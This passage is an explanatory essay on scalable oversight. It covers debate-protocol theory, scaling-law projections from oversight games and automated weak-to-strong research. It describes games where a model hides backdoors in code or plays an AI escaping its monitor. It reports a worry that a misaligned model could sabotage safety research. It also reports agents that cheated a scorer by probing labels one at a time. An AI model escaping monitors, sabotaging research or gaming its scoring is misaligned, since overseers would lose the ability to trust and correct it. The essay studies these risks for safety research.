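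Beth Barnes admired the formal work, but said in the same online discussion that she didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. She had always thought the hard part was telling honest arguments apart from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that rejects both is safe, but it can't confirm the honest ones. She also suggested that experiments should aim for very reliable answers, not just a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

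The proof leaves other gaps between theory and practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one requires the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator another way. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of supporting claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has very few claims.

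The guarantee covers average rewards, not every question, and it assumes that human judgement in the final round is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems still to solve. Three of them also found and corrected a mistake in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

The theory is still useful for extrapolation because it identifies conditions that experimenters can check. They could record whether the honest side had a stable argument and could answer each part of it. Success with a stable argument would be evidence only about similar questions, while success without one would be surprising.

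### Extending a trend

Researchers who don't know why a protocol works can still measure how its success changes as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this in the four-game study mentioned earlier. In each game, one language model acts as overseer and another tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion and votes.
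- In Debate, a judge hears two opposing debaters and chooses a side.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a harmful fault in a program and another model inspects it.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether it escaped.

They had models of many different abilities play each role against one another, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. The difference between two ratings gives the overseer's chance of winning:

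P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower she wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. They measured its general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On that scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten votes out of eleven. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

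| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures are projections, not observed results. They already assume that the overseer divides the gap into the most favourable number of steps, with a trusted model at each step supervising a somewhat stronger one. The estimates fall further for larger gaps. The higher figure for debate, 51.7%, is hardly better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

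The separate lines for judges and debaters are more encouraging about debate than this total. On questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, more able judges did better, but more able debaters did not defeat judges more often. This suggests that the two debaters' abilities may largely cancel out, as the mechanism requires. The same pattern held on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set more able judges hardly did better either.

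In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than inspectors as general ability rose. Engels and colleagues found that, among backdoors that worked, more able attackers were no better at hiding them. These attackers won more often because they were more likely to write a working backdoor. This improvement should level off once nearly every attacker can do so. The limit appears only when writing and hiding backdoors are measured separately, so extending the overall trend would miss it and could make the outlook for oversight seem too bleak.

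Engels and colleagues expected skill in a game to stop rising once models play it nearly perfectly, but they assumed no such limit in their projections. They also told models to deceive instead of training them to, and their games were simpler than real oversight. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect which answers people like as well as how capable a model is. The projections are therefore a reason to expect oversight across large capability gaps to be difficult, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

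### One small step at a time

In the comments on Hubinger's post, Garriga-Alonso proposed an induction in which each aligned generation of AI helps align the next, which would avoid large capability gaps between supervisor and model. He argued that a new model is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can establish its basic values early. He took Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, as evidence that the process has a good starting point.

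Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. He expected the gaps to grow because he thought progress was smooth but exponential.

Another commenter, who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, replied that whether the gap between successive models grows depends on the unit. If successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours, the gaps grow when measured in hours, but each is one doubling. The commenter preferred scores based on how often one model outperforms another. Those scores had risen roughly in a straight line while new models were appearing more often, so the gap between releases was not growing on that measure.

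The commenter also gave a reason for counting in doublings. A model that completes one-hour tasks half the time could complete a two-hour task about a quarter of the time, if somebody divided it into two one-hour parts. The next model completes the two-hour task half the time, and the same comparison holds after every doubling. Hubinger answered that people can't always divide a task this way, and that the task here is overseeing a system smarter than the overseer. He also pointed out that AI revenue was growing exponentially, which he took as a sign of how quickly the range of tasks AI could do was changing.

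Equal gaps in general ability give equal odds of successful oversight only if skill at overseeing rises as fast as skill at evading oversight. Researchers would have to measure the success rate for one pair of models after another, because choosing a unit for the gap can't show how hard oversight will be.

Even a high success rate may not be enough, because the steps build on each other. If each has a 95% chance of success given that the previous ones succeeded, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

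0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

For the whole sequence to have a 95% chance of succeeding, each step would need a chance of about 99.5%. A sandwiching experiment can't distinguish 95% from 99.5% for such a step, because the whole experiment, even with a few hundred questions, is at best one example of a step.

The calculation assumes that a failed step ruins everything after it. Garriga-Alonso disagreed, because he expected people to fail many times and learn from their mistakes, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. If developers notice and repair half of all failures, the chance of success rises to 97.5% per step and about 78% over ten steps. Hubinger worried mainly about failures that stay hidden. A misaligned model that does safety research could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself. Garriga-Alonso expected such sabotage to be visible in the model's written reasoning or its internal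 activity.

Smaller steps make each success more likely but add more places to fail. Engels and colleagues' formula shows the trade-off. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, but loses one point of it for every point by which the opponent is more capable. These are her chances of supervising across a gap of 400 points:

| Number of steps | Success per step | Success overall |
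|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. If the opponent had the advantage at equal ability, extra steps would only make oversight worse. Anyone proposing step-by-step oversight therefore needs a reason to expect the overseer to have a large advantage.

One possible source is computing power. The commenter who had attributed the first sandwiching result to complementary skills understood the long-term plan to be using AI overseers with more computing power than the system they supervise. He didn't think the experiment provided much evidence about whether this would work.

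### A direct test of transfer

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether oversight methods developed on small models carry over to other tasks and to a larger model. The methods were for weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people and the stronger one for an AI that surpasses them. Researchers keep the correct labels for scoring, and calculate

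performance gap recovered = (score with weak labels − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Liu and colleagues had AI agents look for better methods. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

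The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained from many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score best. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected, but repeated scoring can also favour methods that happen to suit one test. Yudkowsky had warned of the same danger when researchers try too many times to get a protocol past the experts.

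The researchers therefore applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming, where the models judged whether solutions were correct. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

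The researchers could explain this failure. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's own judgements before training, and these were much less accurate on programming, so a step that had produced the original success was missing from the new setting. Someone using Steel's method would look for this kind of difference before relying on the result.

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its regular training system. The score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account it had recovered 0.78 of the original gap, while another method had reached 0.97. The method Anthropic tried estimates which of the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects them before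 training. Sonnet 4's preferences between the answers were too slight for the method to correct much.

The researchers suspected that they had measured those preferences badly, because they had only asked the model to choose A or B without reasoning first. Their result still shows that a large gain on small models can disappear at the next test, even when the researchers know the method well and want it to succeed. But one attempt with one method can't show that weak-to-strong supervision fails on large models.

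A follow-up later in 2026 had better results with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had used. But researchers could already measure all ten problems with public benchmarks, so the study is evidence that training methods can transfer between models, not that a weak overseer can supervise a stronger one.
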